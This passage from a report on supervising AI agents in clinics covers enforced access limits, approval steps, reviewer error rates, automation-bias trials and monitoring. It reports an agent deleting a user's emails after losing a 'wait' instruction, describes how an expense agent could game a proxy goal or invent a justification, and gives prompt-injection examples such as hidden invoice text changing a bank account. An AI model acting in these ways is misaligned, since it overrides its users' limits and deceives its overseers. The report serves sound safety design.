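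The environment where the agent runs determines which files, websites and systems the agent can reach, so limits on data belong there. The same agent could do much more damage on a laptop inside a hospital's network than on a personal phone. Anthropic observes that most policy debate is about the model, but that attackers can exploit even a well-trained model through an overly permissive tool or an exposed environment.

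### Instructions and access

Many limits can be written as instructions or enforced through permissions. For example, a clinic can tell an agent not to delete emails, or give it an email login that doesn't allow deletion.

A case from February 2026 shows how much this choice matters. Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, was testing OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant agent. According to TechBriefly (2026), Yue told it to suggest which emails to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to." The agent performed well for weeks on a low-stakes test inbox, but when Yue connected it to a much larger, real inbox, it deleted more than 200 emails. *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that Yue couldn't stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer. Accounts of the damage differ, and the AI Incident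 Database's *Incident 1542* describes an attempt to delete emails.

Yue explains in Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails* that the real inbox was large enough to trigger compaction, in which the software condenses an agent's earlier context to make room for more. She says the agent lost the instruction to wait during compaction.

The wording was clear and the trial had gone well, but the limit existed only as text in the agent's working memory. If the agent's login had let it read and label emails but not delete them, losing the instruction would have done little harm. *Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (2026) likewise found that telling a model to seek approval before dangerous operations was not enough to make it do so, because "a prompt is a request, not an enforcement mechanism."

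IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), guidance from Singapore's digital-industry regulator, recommends access controls rather than prompts for this reason. It also advises organisations to attempt forbidden actions before deployment to check that the software blocks them. One of its case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data-privacy company. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues the agent a digital credential that specifies which employee records it may use, the caps on expense claims and the largest total it may transfer. Secure hardware checks every action against the credential and blocks any the credential doesn't allow. The agent could still make a mistake within those limits, such as approving a doubtful claim below the cap.

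Enforced limits can also fail. InfoQ's *Anthropic Details How It Contains Claude Across Web, Code, and Cowork* (2026) reports that Anthropic favours fixed limits on an agent's files, network and execution environment, but had to revise its designs after failures, including some that involved data routes it had permitted. For example, an expense agent must send data to the expense system, so it could put private information in a comment box there.

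It is also hard to know in advance how little access an agent needs. *Least privilege*, a basic rule of computer security, gives each program only the access its function requires. But *Systems Security Foundations for Agentic Computing* (2025) points out that a language model can perform many functions, and that existing work hasn't solved how to specify the right policy. Software might infer one from the user's request, or an administrator might write it. Starting with too little access and adding more when the agent asks is slower, but a mistake in the policy then leads to a request for more access rather than to damage.

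Access settings can't enforce every limit, so some have to remain instructions. For example, a clinic can use these settings to stop an agent from opening a file, but not to make it describe a patient's symptoms fairly.

### The expense claim

Anthropic's own example of an agent at work is an expense claim, which is simple enough to write out in full. Suppose the cardiologist returns from a conference with nine receipts, including one from a hotel that charged $240 a night. A first draft of the agent's directions might look like this:

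| | Instruction | What the software enforces |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | File the cardiologist's conference receipts as expense claims | The login works only for the cardiologist's own claims |
| Done | The expense system has accepted a claim for every receipt | Nothing |
| Data and tools | Use the receipts folder and the expense system | The agent can read that folder but can't open email or the shared drive |
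| Never | Never claim more than the receipts show | The system blocks claims above $3,000 in total |
| Stop and ask | Ask before submitting, when a receipt is unreadable, when the system flags a claim, or when another file is needed | The submit button works only after the cardiologist confirms |
| Questions | Ask the cardiologist about the trip and the finance clerk about the rules | Access ends on Friday at 5 p.m. |

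The agent transcribes each photo, extracts the amount and vendor, chooses a category and, once the cardiologist confirms, submits the claims. The system flags the hotel charge for exceeding the nightly cap. In Anthropic's account, Claude might then notice that it doesn't know the cap or what other rules apply, and ask whether to get the expense policy from the company's shared drive before trying again.

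The question is necessary, even though reading a policy seems harmless, because the shared drive could also contain salaries and patient lists, and the cardiologist has never allowed the agent to use it. The cardiologist agrees, and the software opens only that file instead of the whole drive. Under IMDA's rule of thumb, people also shouldn't be able to give an agent more access than they have themselves.

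Suppose the policy sets the cap at $200 and allows exceptions if the traveller gives a reason. The directions don't cover who writes the reason, so the agent could easily fill it in with "no cheaper room was available near the venue", which is plausible but possibly false. The cardiologist might then confirm it without checking whether it's true.

To fix this, the clinic adds an instruction, "Never write a reason for an exception; ask the cardiologist for it." It also removes the agent's write access to that box, so the cardiologist has to fill it in. The agent can still prepare the rest of the claim.

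### Approving each action or the whole plan

Setting a permission for each action is manageable when a task has only a few actions. Anthropic warns that when there are dozens, the repeated prompts slow the work down and users sometimes stop paying attention to them. OpenAI similarly worries that scopes that are too narrow could teach people to confirm everything automatically.

Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, has a Plan Mode in which the agent shows its whole plan before it does anything. The user can edit the plan, approve it once and still intervene later. Anthropic finds that users tend to want to judge the overall strategy rather than individual steps, though it gives no figures for this.

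A plan shows the user the agent's assumptions before the agent acts on them. The *Model Spec* gives an example in which a user asks for a business trip to London with flights from San Francisco and a hotel near Canary Wharf. Before booking, the agent lists what it intends to do, including non-stop flights, a $4,000 budget and a 24-hour deadline, none of which the user had mentioned. If the agent had instead asked for approval of the flight and then the hotel, the user would have seen each price but might never have seen the total.

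The plan for the conference expenses might include three hotel nights even though the cardiologist stayed the third for pleasure. The cardiologist would notice this more easily in a short list than in the seventh approval prompt in a row. IMDA suggests letting people edit a plan instead of only accepting or rejecting it, so the cardiologist could cross out the third night and approve the rest.

Software can also use the plan to limit access. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends giving an agent only the tools that each phase of its plan requires. The expense agent would have no submission tool while reading receipts, so text on a receipt could not make it submit a claim during that phase.

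But a plan can't include what the agent will only discover later. The cardiologist could approve "submit the hotel receipt" without anyone foreseeing the flag, the missing policy or the need for a reason. A plan also lists actions without their contents, so someone approving "submit nine claims" can't see from it that the agent has read $48 as $480.

If the agent revises its plan, the old approval shouldn't cover the new part. OpenAI requires agents to stay within the agreed scope even when exceeding it seems to be in the user's interest, and to ask when they can't finish the task within that scope. For the expenses, the user could reasonably approve the plan once and check the finished claims before submission. Between those two points, the agent would ask for approval only if it needed another file, a different recipient or more money.

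### Standing orders as a precedent

Hospitals dealt with a similar problem long before AI agents. A standing order lets a nurse start a test or treatment without a doctor's order for that patient, if the patient meets written criteria. For example, a nurse might run a strep test on anyone who arrives with a fever and a sore throat. Pharmacists can act similarly under drug-therapy protocols and collaborative agreements with prescribers.

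The American Medical Association's *Are standing orders for routine care prohibited?* (2026) summarises the conditions for using standing orders in American hospitals. Medical, nursing and pharmacy leaders must approve the orders and review them regularly. The orders must follow evidence-based guidelines and have clear criteria for when to start them, and a responsible practitioner must promptly sign each use.

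The signature can come after the treatment. Early in 2008 the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the federal agency that sets these conditions, issued guidance requiring a practitioner's order before staff could start a standing order for drugs. CMS's *"Standing Orders" in Hospitals* (2008) withdrew that guidance because it could cause confusion about whether rapid response teams were free to act in an emergency.

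Some actions can't be authorized by a standing order at all. Federal rules reproduced by the California Hospital Association (2011) forbid standing orders for restraining or secluding a patient. Washington State forbids dispensing Schedule II drugs, which include many opioids, under a standing order (Washington State Board of Nursing, 2023). Bans like these are a good model for an agent's list of forbidden actions because they don't depend on anyone's judgment of the circumstances.

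The comparison fails mainly because a nurse adds a lot to the written order. A nurse can notice when a patient who meets every criterion looks too ill for the standard treatment. CMS encourages staff to raise concerns about drug orders and expects them to resolve any questions before giving the drug. Training and licensing also limit what a nurse may decide. Horty Springer (2019), a law firm, quotes CMS's rule that hospitals may not use standing orders to push staff into clinical decisions outside their scope of practice. A standing order can therefore omit a lot. An agent has no licence, so its directions and access have to cover much of what a nurse's judgement, training and licence would.

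Nurses are also unlikely to forget a standing order halfway through a task, or to mistake a sentence in a patient's letter for a new order. A nurse who follows a badly written criterion treats one patient at a time, among colleagues who may notice the problem. An agent could apply the same criterion to everyone on a list within minutes.

### How poor direction shows

The draft directions for the expense claim still have two faults. The first is that they count the task as done when the expense system accepts the claim. Acceptance is a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the honest and complete claims the clinic wants. Once the agent knows the cap from the policy, it could file $200 of each hotel night as lodging and the other $40 as meals. The system would accept both, the total would match the receipt, and the agent would have met its goal without breaking any written rule.

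The clinic could define the task as done when every receipt is either accepted under its true category or on a list of open questions. The agent would then have an acceptable way to finish without getting every claim through. This is more useful than forbidding the agent to split a receipt, because it might find another way around the cap.

The draft's second fault is that it doesn't say what happens when nobody answers the agent's question. If the cardiologist is in surgery all afternoon, an agent still pursuing its goal may treat silence as permission. Yue's agent lost the instruction to wait and went ahead without approval. IMDA recommends denying an action by default when no supervisor is reachable. CMS applied the same principle to medical records in 2008, so a doctor's failure to disapprove an entry within a set time doesn't count as signing it. The clinic could add that no answer means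 no, and that the question goes to the finance clerk after two working days.

Even good directions can fail if the agent follows instructions in a document it was only supposed to read. Security researchers call this prompt injection. Anthropic gives the example of an email containing an instruction to forward the last ten messages to a stranger. A hotel invoice could contain an instruction to change the repayment account, written in white text on a white background so that the cardiologist wouldn't see it but the agent might still read it.

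OpenAI's *Model Spec* gives text in documents and tool results no authority by default, so OpenAI's models should treat any instructions there as information. Users can still give a document some authority, as the cardiologist does in the expense example by sending the agent to the policy that will govern the claim. In a *Model Spec* example of how this can go wrong, a user tells an agent to follow the security instructions on a company wiki, but an attacker has added an instruction to turn off two-factor authentication. The agent should question the change and ask the user to confirm it. The cardiologist can also reduce the risk by letting the policy determine caps and required documents, but not bank accounts or permissions.

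Anthropic trains its models to recognise these attacks and monitors for them, but doesn't consider its safeguards a guarantee, so it urges customers to be careful about which tools and data they give an agent. An agent that can't change bank details can't carry out the instruction in the invoice, even if it treats the instruction as genuine. Terminal 3 goes further. Its payroll agent works with reference codes and never receives salaries or account numbers, so a hidden instruction can't make it reveal them.

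## Approving consequential actions

Limits on an agent's access stop it from doing things nobody wants. They don't help much with actions the clinic does want but can't easily undo, such as submitting the heart MRI request or sending an appeal. For these the clinic can require prior approval, in which a person authorises one specific action before it takes effect. (This is separate from the insurer's prior authorisation.)

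### How an approval step works

The agent fills in the request, attaches the records and stops. The software holds the request, and the agent can't release it. A clerk or the cardiologist then reviews the proposed action with its evidence and approves, edits or rejects it. After an approval, the software submits the request and the agent tracks its progress. After a rejection, the agent receives the reason and either revises the request or abandons it.

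Developers typically write the approval step into each agent's own workflow, so a hospital with ten agents may have ten different rules about who approves what. Cheng and Cheng propose a single component that all the agents share. An agent sends it a structured request containing the state of the task, the proposed action, the agent's confidence and any constraints. The component compares the request with written criteria and may return an automatic decision if no person is needed. Otherwise it looks up who currently holds the right role and contacts them, perhaps by text message if the request is urgent and by email if not. The person can approve, reject or defer. The agent either checks the component at intervals for the outcome or provides an address where the component can send it.

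With this design, a hospital could change the rule for appeals once instead of ten times, and all its approvals would be in one log. But the design only works if the agent calls the component, so the submission tool should refuse any request without a matching approval.

A letter that the agent rewrites after approval needs a new approval, as a revised plan does. The facts can also change while a request waits. The patient might have the scan in hospital over the weekend, so the software should check the record again just before it submits anything.

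### What the approver sees

Google's experimental system g-AMIE has a good example of an approval screen (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025, *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI*). The system interviews patients by text about their symptoms. It isn't allowed to give a patient individual medical advice, and a second AI agent checks each reply for advice before the patient sees it. After the interview, g-AMIE writes a clinical note and drafts a message to the patient with a diagnosis and a plan. A primary care doctor later reviews both and decides whether to send the message.

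The team designed the doctor's screen with ten outpatient physicians. It shows the full interview transcript, the note and the draft message side by side. The doctor can edit the note and the message, then sign off or ask for a follow-up consultation.

The transcript is the most important part, because it lets the doctor compare what the AI wrote with what the patient said. In one case, g-AMIE overlooked the pain in the patient's upper right abdomen and so rated an inflamed gallbladder as less likely. A doctor reading only the note would find it coherent. For the MRI request, the equivalent is to show the cardiologist's original note beside the agent's letter.

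The options on the approval screen also matter. In interviews afterwards, the overseeing doctors said the system gave them too little flexibility to escalate a case or contact the patient directly, and Vedadi and colleagues accept that a different screen might have led to different decisions. A clerk who can only approve or reject will probably approve despite a small doubt about a date. A button that sends a question to the cardiologist would let the clerk ask about it.

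### When nobody answers

Cheng and Cheng's design lets a person defer a decision but sets no limit on how long the agent waits. An agent could keep prompting people about an MRI request for weeks while everyone assumes someone else is handling it.

IMDA's default treats an unanswered approval request as a refusal, which protects against a wrong submission but leaves the patient without a scan. As with the expense claim, the approval request should go to a named deputy after a set time, and the software should notify the cardiologist that the submission has not gone out.

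The opposite default is for the agent to go ahead unless someone objects in time, as at level 6 of Sheridan and Verplank's scale. That can be reasonable for an appointment reminder, which does little harm if it is wrong. It would be a bad default for an appeal, because once the appeal was sent, the clinic couldn't tell whether the cardiologist had agreed to it or had been in surgery and never seen it.

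A clinic can also make sure that someone is always available. Vedadi and colleagues describe Mo, a chat agent from the telehealth company Alan. A general practitioner must rate each of Mo's replies within 15 minutes. Patients don't wait long, but the service can handle only as many conversations as its doctors can follow. With g-AMIE, the doctor reviews the case after the interview, which is easier to fit into a working day. Most MRI requests could wait for review sessions at noon and five.

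### How many errors get through

Suppose the agent prepares 1,000 submissions and gets 2% of them wrong, as in the earlier calculation of when approval is worth its cost. A reviewer who detects 60% of errors catches 12 of the 20 wrong submissions and lets 8 through. This reduces the share of wrong submissions among those that go out from 2% to about 0.8%.

| Detection rate | Wrong actions caught | Wrong actions let through | Share of all actions approved |
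|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 12 | 8 | 98.8% |
| 35% | 7 | 13 | 99.3% |
| 10% | 2 | 18 | 99.8% |

The table assumes that the reviewer never rejects a correct submission. Its last column shows that a clinic can learn little from its approval log, because the least attentive reviewer approves almost everything, as would a careful reviewer of an excellent agent. Cheng and Cheng suggest that repeated approval of similar actions may indicate that an organisation can safely automate them, but it may equally indicate that the approver has stopped reading the submissions.

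The work is also tedious, since the reviewer sees 49 correct requests for each wrong one. At two minutes each, 1,000 reviews take about 33 hours, or nearly three hours for every error caught at the 60% rate. If the reviewer also rejects 1% of the correct requests, that adds about ten false alarms to the 12 real catches, so the agent's developers can't treat every rejection as proof of a mistake.

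### Experiments with planted errors

The 60% is an assumption. Researchers can measure a detection rate by planting errors, because they then know what a reviewer should have found.

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, by Qazi and colleagues, reports a trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's recommendations or ordinary references. Half received unmodified recommendations, and the other half received recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Three other physicians then scored the answers without knowing which group each came from.

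The physicians given sound advice scored 84.9% on average, and those given partly flawed advice scored 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the top diagnosis alone, it was 18 points. Since half of the second group's advice was sound, the loss on the three flawed cases may have been about twice the average difference. Using the AI was optional, but NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of participants in both groups consulted it.

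Qazi and colleagues attribute the loss to automation bias. Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu replied that it is the ordinary effect of wrong information. Their objection is fair, because a physician who received a wrong laboratory result would also do worse, and nobody would attribute that to a bias towards laboratories. To isolate automation bias, a trial would have to give some physicians the same flawed advice under a colleague's name. A clinic that relies on approval loses the same number of patients' requests under either explanation, but the remedy differs. Warnings about AI might help if people trust machines too much, but if plausible wrong information misleads almost anyone, the approver needs independent evidence to compare it with.

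A second experiment is closer to approving an agent's action, because the participants' decision was whether to send something. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes a simulation in which 20 primary care doctors from the Baltimore and Washington area reviewed 18 AI-drafted replies to patients. Four drafts contained serious errors:

- a misspelt drug name
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination
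- no recognition that the patient's symptoms could mean a blood clot
- a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, treated as a stomach bug

At least 65% of the doctors missed each error, and only one doctor corrected all four. Between 35% and 45% sent each faulty draft unedited, so at least four of the 20 doctors edited each draft but left the error in. They may have improved the tone or shortened a sentence without checking the medical content, so an edit shows only that someone read part of the message.

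Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% thought the drafts were safe to use. If a clinic's approvers caught 35% of wrong submissions, the doctors' rate for the error they caught most often, 13 of the 20 would still go out.

The doctors might have read real messages more carefully, since they didn't know these patients and nobody could come to harm. On the other hand, more than a fifth of the drafts were faulty. The researchers think the good drafts may have made the doctors less attentive, and an agent that is wrong only 2% of the time would give its approvers many more good drafts in a row.

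### Sign-off in daily work

Healthcare staff often leave AI-drafted replies to patients unused or edit them before sending. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) examined the computer logs of 75 healthcare professionals at a New York health system and found that they used only 19.4% of the drafts offered. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* also found that use was low in live pilots and that clinicians nearly always had to edit the drafts before sending them.

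These figures are only partly reassuring. A doctor can freely ignore a draft reply and write a new one, but a clerk who rejects an agent's finished MRI request has to explain why and perhaps prepare the request by hand. The figures also don't show how carefully staff checked the fifth of drafts they used.

AI scribes, which listen to the consultation and draft the clinical note, are a closer comparison because the doctor has to sign it. Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026), in *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, report a two-month pilot in 2024 at UC Davis Health in California, where 31 physicians produced 7,545 notes with a scribe. The vendor could supply editing data for 960 individual notes. Physicians left 143 of these (14.9%) unedited, and in the median note they changed 9% of the words. One physician changed an average of 1.9% of the words and another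 changed 69.3%.

Many of the unedited notes probably needed no editing. Physicians in the same study rated 356 drafts for errors and found no problem in 68% of them, which is a good reason to doubt that the 14.9% is proof of rubber-stamping.

More worryingly, 19 drafts (5.3%) had an error that could cause serious harm if nobody corrected it. One draft wrongly stated that a patient had diabetes, and another added an instruction to start aspirin. If the 143 unedited notes had serious errors at the same rate, about eight would contain one. The real number could be lower, because physicians may have left the most accurate notes unedited. It could also be higher, because the physicians rated their own patients' notes and could report only the errors they noticed. Taylor and colleagues didn't compare the final notes with recordings, so the pilot doesn't show what share of errors the physicians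 caught.

The American health insurer Cigna provides an extreme example of fast sign-off. ProPublica reported in 2023 that Cigna's PxDx system let its doctors reject claims on medical grounds without opening the patient's file. According to company documents, the doctors denied more than 300,000 requests for payment in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. PxDx was an algorithm rather than an AI agent, but the doctors had the same task as someone who approves an agent's actions.

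Patients sued Cigna over its use of an algorithm to deny claims, and at the end of March 2025 a federal judge in California, Dale Drozd, allowed part of the case to continue. The health plans required a medical director to decide whether care was necessary. Cigna argued that it met the plans' requirements because its doctors used the algorithm, according to Courthouse News' *Judge advances case over Cigna use of algorithms to deny health claims* (2025). Drozd found that the plans didn't permit an algorithm to decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button."

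Drozd ruled only on whether the patients had made a plausible claim, and hadn't yet heard the evidence. He dismissed three patients' claims because the algorithm had not assessed their insurance claims. He also dismissed the claims for wrongly denied benefits, though Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) notes that the patients could amend and refile them.

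Both sides were still collecting evidence in August 2026, when they filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). By then Cigna had handed over nearly 2.1 million pages. Under the proposed schedule, the parties would argue until March 2027 about whether the patients can sue as a class, and the trial date is November 30, 2027. A parallel class action about PxDx is under way in Connecticut. It is still unsettled how much a medical director must read for a decision to count as theirs, but organisations would be unwise to assume that a click is enough.

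### When the approver's edits don't help

Besides missing errors, approvers can make good work worse. The g-AMIE study is one of the few to measure this effect.

Actors played patients in 60 scenarios. In each one, they consulted by text with g-AMIE, with a recently qualified primary care doctor, and with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. None of the three was allowed to give advice. Twenty experienced doctors then reviewed the notes and draft messages without knowing who had written them. The researchers told these doctors to act as though they were responsible for the patient. Another group of physicians judged the results.

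The overseeing doctors accepted g-AMIE's message, with or without edits, in 56 of the 60 scenarios. Their edits improved the quality of the diagnoses in four scenarios and reduced it in 13. The independent physicians rated the overseer's decision favourably in only half of the g-AMIE cases, mostly because they disagreed with the overseer's edits to the note, but this was still a higher share than for either human group. Review took doctors about 40% less time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier study.

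g-AMIE may have been better at diagnosis than its overseers, which would explain why their changes tended to make things worse. Its first diagnosis was right in 81.7% of scenarios. But the main reason to have an overseer is to stop dangerous mistakes, not to raise average quality. A doctor who makes 13 notes slightly worse but stops one dangerous message may be well worth having, and 60 scenarios are too few to show how often overseers would stop one. Vedadi and colleagues also suspect that the usual standards for a good note, such as brevity, don't work well for AI-written notes, so the overseers and the judges may have been looking for different things.

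Doctors consistently corrected the details that g-AMIE had made up, according to the researchers' qualitative review. This suggests giving approvers a narrower task. The cardiologist could check the letter's claims against the record, and change its argument only for a stated reason.

### Why a second reviewer helps less than expected

A clinic that isn't satisfied with 8 missed errors might add a second reviewer. If each reviewer misses 40% of errors independently of the other, both miss 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, and about 3 of the 20 wrong submissions go out.

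Two reviewers usually tend to miss the same errors, because some errors are harder to see than others. Suppose 12 of 20 errors are visible on the approval screen and the other 8 are in attachments that nobody opens. Each reviewer catches the same 12 errors, or 60%, so the second reviewer adds nothing.

Most cases lie somewhere in between. Suppose that 10 errors are easy and a reviewer misses each with a probability of 10%, while 10 are hard and the probability is 70%. The average miss rate is still 40%. Two reviewers who work separately both miss 1% of the easy errors and 49% of the hard ones, so about 5 errors get through. In general, if *m* is the probability of missing a particular error,

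**chance that both miss = (average of *m*)² + variance of *m*.**

Here the sum is 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25. When the errors differ more in difficulty, the variance is larger and a second reviewer adds less.

The second reviewer should therefore see something different from the first. A clerk could check dates and membership numbers against the record while the cardiologist checks the clinical claims. It also helps if neither knows what the other decided, since either has less reason to look closely if they expect the other to read everything.

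### Remedies

A different kind of second reviewer has the best experimental support so far. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design of the earlier trial with 72 AI-trained physicians and a newer model, ChatGPT-5.1. This time all the physicians received advice with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. Half of them also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark and a rating of its advice on the particular case, shown as a number and a coloured traffic light. The rating was based on the average judgement of three AI models from different families.

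The physicians who saw the cues scored 7.6 percentage points higher. The confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small. Qazi and colleagues tested both cues together, so it's unclear which one helped. The traffic light seems more likely, because it showed physicians where to look, whereas a general accuracy figure is the same for every case. For the MRI, other models could compare each letter with the chart and mark doubtful sentences in red. But a green light on a wrong letter could make the cardiologist less careful than no light at all.

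Another common suggestion is that people should form their own view before they see the AI's. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, tested this with 70 American clinicians, who had an hour for up to six cases with a customised version of GPT-4. One group diagnosed each case before seeing the AI's opinion, while the other saw the AI's opinion first. In both groups, the system could then show where the clinician and the AI agreed and disagreed, and criticise each diagnosis.

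Clinicians who went first averaged 82%, those who saw the AI first averaged 85%, and those with only conventional resources averaged 75%. The 3-point difference between the first two groups was not statistically significant, but the trial was large enough to detect only a difference of about 10 points. The clinicians who saw the AI first did significantly better, by 8.9%, on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most for the patient.

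This is weak support for forming one's own view first, but it doesn't refute the idea. The AI scored 87% on its own, so clinicians generally gained by following it. An independent view is meant to protect against wrong advice, and Everett and colleagues didn't deliberately include any. Even so, the first group's scores for diagnosis and next steps fell in 12 cases and rose in 52 after clinicians saw the AI's opinion.

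The trial also found, unexpectedly, that when clinicians entered their own diagnoses first, the AI tended to repeat them, even though it had been instructed to disregard them. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the clinician went first and 3% when the AI did. A clinic that wants two independent opinions should keep the person's answer from the agent until the agent has finished. For the MRI, the cardiologist could write one line about why the patient needs the scan before opening the agent's letter. In the trial, having the clinician go first added about one to one and a half minutes per case, so this is practical for appeals but perhaps not for every routine request.

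Showing the AI's reasoning has more mixed results. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) gave 101 American radiologists 20 cases each. Some had no AI, and the others received GPT-4's diagnosis as a plain answer, a list of five possible diagnoses, or a step-by-step explanation. Radiologists given the explanation were right 12.2 percentage points more often than those without AI, and 7.2 points more often than those given the plain answer.

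In Spitzer and colleagues' study, when both the diagnosis and the explanation were wrong, radiologists followed GPT-4's step-by-step version 30.4% of the time and its plain answer 30.6% of the time. This casts doubt on the study's conclusion that visible reasoning helps physicians find errors. The step-by-step version did better overall partly because GPT-4 was right more often when it reasoned in steps (80% of cases compared with 75%), and partly because radiologists were more willing to accept its correct answers. They accepted a correct diagnosis 94% of the time even when the explanation for it was wrong, which suggests that many were not checking the explanation closely.

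The list of five misled radiologists the most. They followed its first entry 80% of the time when the diagnosis and explanation were wrong, perhaps because a list looks complete and people stop thinking of other possibilities. An agent that shows the cardiologist five possible grounds for an appeal could have the same effect.

The same model writes the diagnosis and the explanation, so an error in one can easily carry over to the other. Sources such as the transcript in g-AMIE and the cardiologist's original note exist independently of what the AI wrote. Vedadi and colleagues found that doctors corrected invented details, but the study had no comparison group without the transcript, so this only suggests that the transcript helped. Even so, the finding favors linking each claim to its source over adding another paragraph of reasoning.

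A clinic can also plant test errors in its own approval queue, as the researchers did in their experiments. The software would have to cancel any planted request that someone approves. The clinic can then estimate its own detection rate instead of assuming 60%, but it needs quite a few tests to do so. If staff catch 12 of 20 planted errors, the true rate could be from about 36% to 81%. If they catch 60 of 100, the range narrows to roughly 50% to 70%. The planted errors must also resemble the agent's real ones, or staff will become good at finding misspelt names and continue to miss old scans.

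Planting errors might also keep people alert, since adding 20 to 1,000 requests would double the number a clerk could find. But it may not help much, since most doctors in the message simulation missed the faulty drafts even though these made up four of the 18.

The last remedy is to ask for fewer approvals. Suppose a clerk who reviews all 1,000 submissions catches 30% of the 20 errors, or 6. The clinic then limits review to the 200 riskiest submissions, which contain 16 of the errors. If the clerk now has time to catch 60% of those, the clerk finds nearly 10 errors with a fifth of the reviews. The clerk catches more errors than before as long as the detection rate rises above 37.5%, and has fewer submissions to review either way. But the clinic has to know which submissions are risky, and a shorter queue doesn't guarantee careful reading, as the simulation showed with doctors who had only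 18 messages to review.

These remedies can work together. For an appeal, the clinic might have time for a one-line opinion from the cardiologist, linked sources and a check by a different AI model. For a routine submission, it might use only the links and the automatic check, and ask a clerk to review it when the check finds a problem.

### The case against relying on the clinician

*Clinician in the loop* (Toro-Tobon and colleagues, BMJ, 2026) argues that clinician review is a flawed solution to the risks of AI. The US Food and Drug Administration, the European Union and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review and approve AI outputs. Toro-Tobon and colleagues object that this shifts responsibility for safety from developers to doctors, who already work at the limits of their time and attention. It also assumes that doctors can reliably find errors in complex systems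 they can't see into while also caring for patients.

Their example is an endocrinologist who examines a patient's thyroid by ultrasound and sees a harmless cyst. An AI tool flags it as probable cancer. If the doctor accepts this, the patient may have an unnecessary biopsy. If the doctor overrides it, they have to document the decision, reassure the patient and justify doing nothing. If the AI turns out to be right, the patient suffers from the delay and the doctor may be liable. Overriding the AI is therefore more work and riskier for the doctor, even when it is better for the patient.

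The same imbalance exists in approving an agent's work. A clerk can approve the MRI request with one click, but a clerk who rejects it has to give a reason and may have to answer for the delay if the request was fine. None of the remedies above changes this. A clinic could reduce the imbalance by making a question as easy to send as an approval, and by not counting reasonable rejections against the clerk.

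The best reply to the BMJ argument is that review can be worthwhile without being reliable enough to be the last line of defence. At the costs assumed earlier, a reviewer who catches 12 of 20 errors saves the clinic three times what the reviews cost. Removing the approval step because it misses the other 8 would make patients less safe unless something better replaced it. Clinicians also did better with AI than without it in Everett and colleagues' trial, and in the g-AMIE study they found details that the AI had invented.

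This argument holds only if the clinic treats approval as a check that is known to miss some errors. Toro-Tobon and colleagues are right that a developer shouldn't release a weaker agent, or a hospital skip its own tests, on the grounds that a doctor will review everything. In the message simulation, the doctors did review everything, and all but one still sent at least one faulty reply.

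## Supervising work that is not approved step by step

Under the clinic's grades for the MRI request, the agent may answer an insurer's question without asking anyone, as long as it sends only documents that a person has already cleared for that request. Suppose a hospital adopts this rule and its agent sends 1,000 such answers a month. Most go out before anyone at the hospital knows that the insurer had a question. Someone still has to find the wrong ones early enough to do something about them.

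### Watching, alerts and review

The most direct way to supervise an agent is to watch it work, but experienced users seem to do little of this. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu interviewed 17 software developers who used coding agents at least weekly for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026). Most never looked at an agent's reasoning unprompted, and the few who followed its log only skimmed it. They reviewed the finished code instead, partly because they had given the agent small, short tasks.

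*From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026), a survey of developers, found that watching was more common, with 57% saying they followed the agent's output and intervened when needed. The two findings may not conflict, since someone who glances at the screen now and then could truthfully give that answer. The developers' most common reasons for intervening were that the agent had misunderstood the task (65%), had chosen a wrong or overcomplicated approach (54%), or had changed more than they asked (51%). A hospital clerk who watched the agent might similarly notice it opening the wrong patient's chart, but would be much less likely to notice last year's date on a scan.

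Alerts save people from watching all the time. Software monitors the agent's actions and alerts a person when it detects certain ones, such as sending a message to a new address or opening a chart that has no open request. Staff may ignore alerts if there are too many. Cursor, which makes software for programmers, uses a second AI model to check actions that its fixed rules don't cover. The model blocks about 4% of them and gives the agent the reason, and the agent can often find a safer way to continue. Users are interrupted in only about 7% of chats. A supervisor should still review the blocked actions occasionally, because an agent that repeatedly tries to open the wrong charts has a problem even if the software always stops it.

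The remaining method is after-the-fact review, in which a person reads the log and checks all or a sample of the completed actions. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) advises organisations to combine monitoring, batch review and AI-assisted oversight according to each action's risk, reversibility and complexity. The hospital could have a clerk review the previous day's answers each morning. A day's delay is acceptable if the agent left out a page, because the clerk can send it later, but sending a patient's records to the wrong insurer should trigger an alert.

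### Pausing and undoing

Finding a mistake helps only if someone can stop the agent and repair the damage. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency off-switches and rollbacks may not work when agents act very fast or irreversibly. An off-switch also has to work without the agent's cooperation. Yue's agent deleted emails while she tried to stop it from a phone. A button that cut off its access to the inbox would have served her better.

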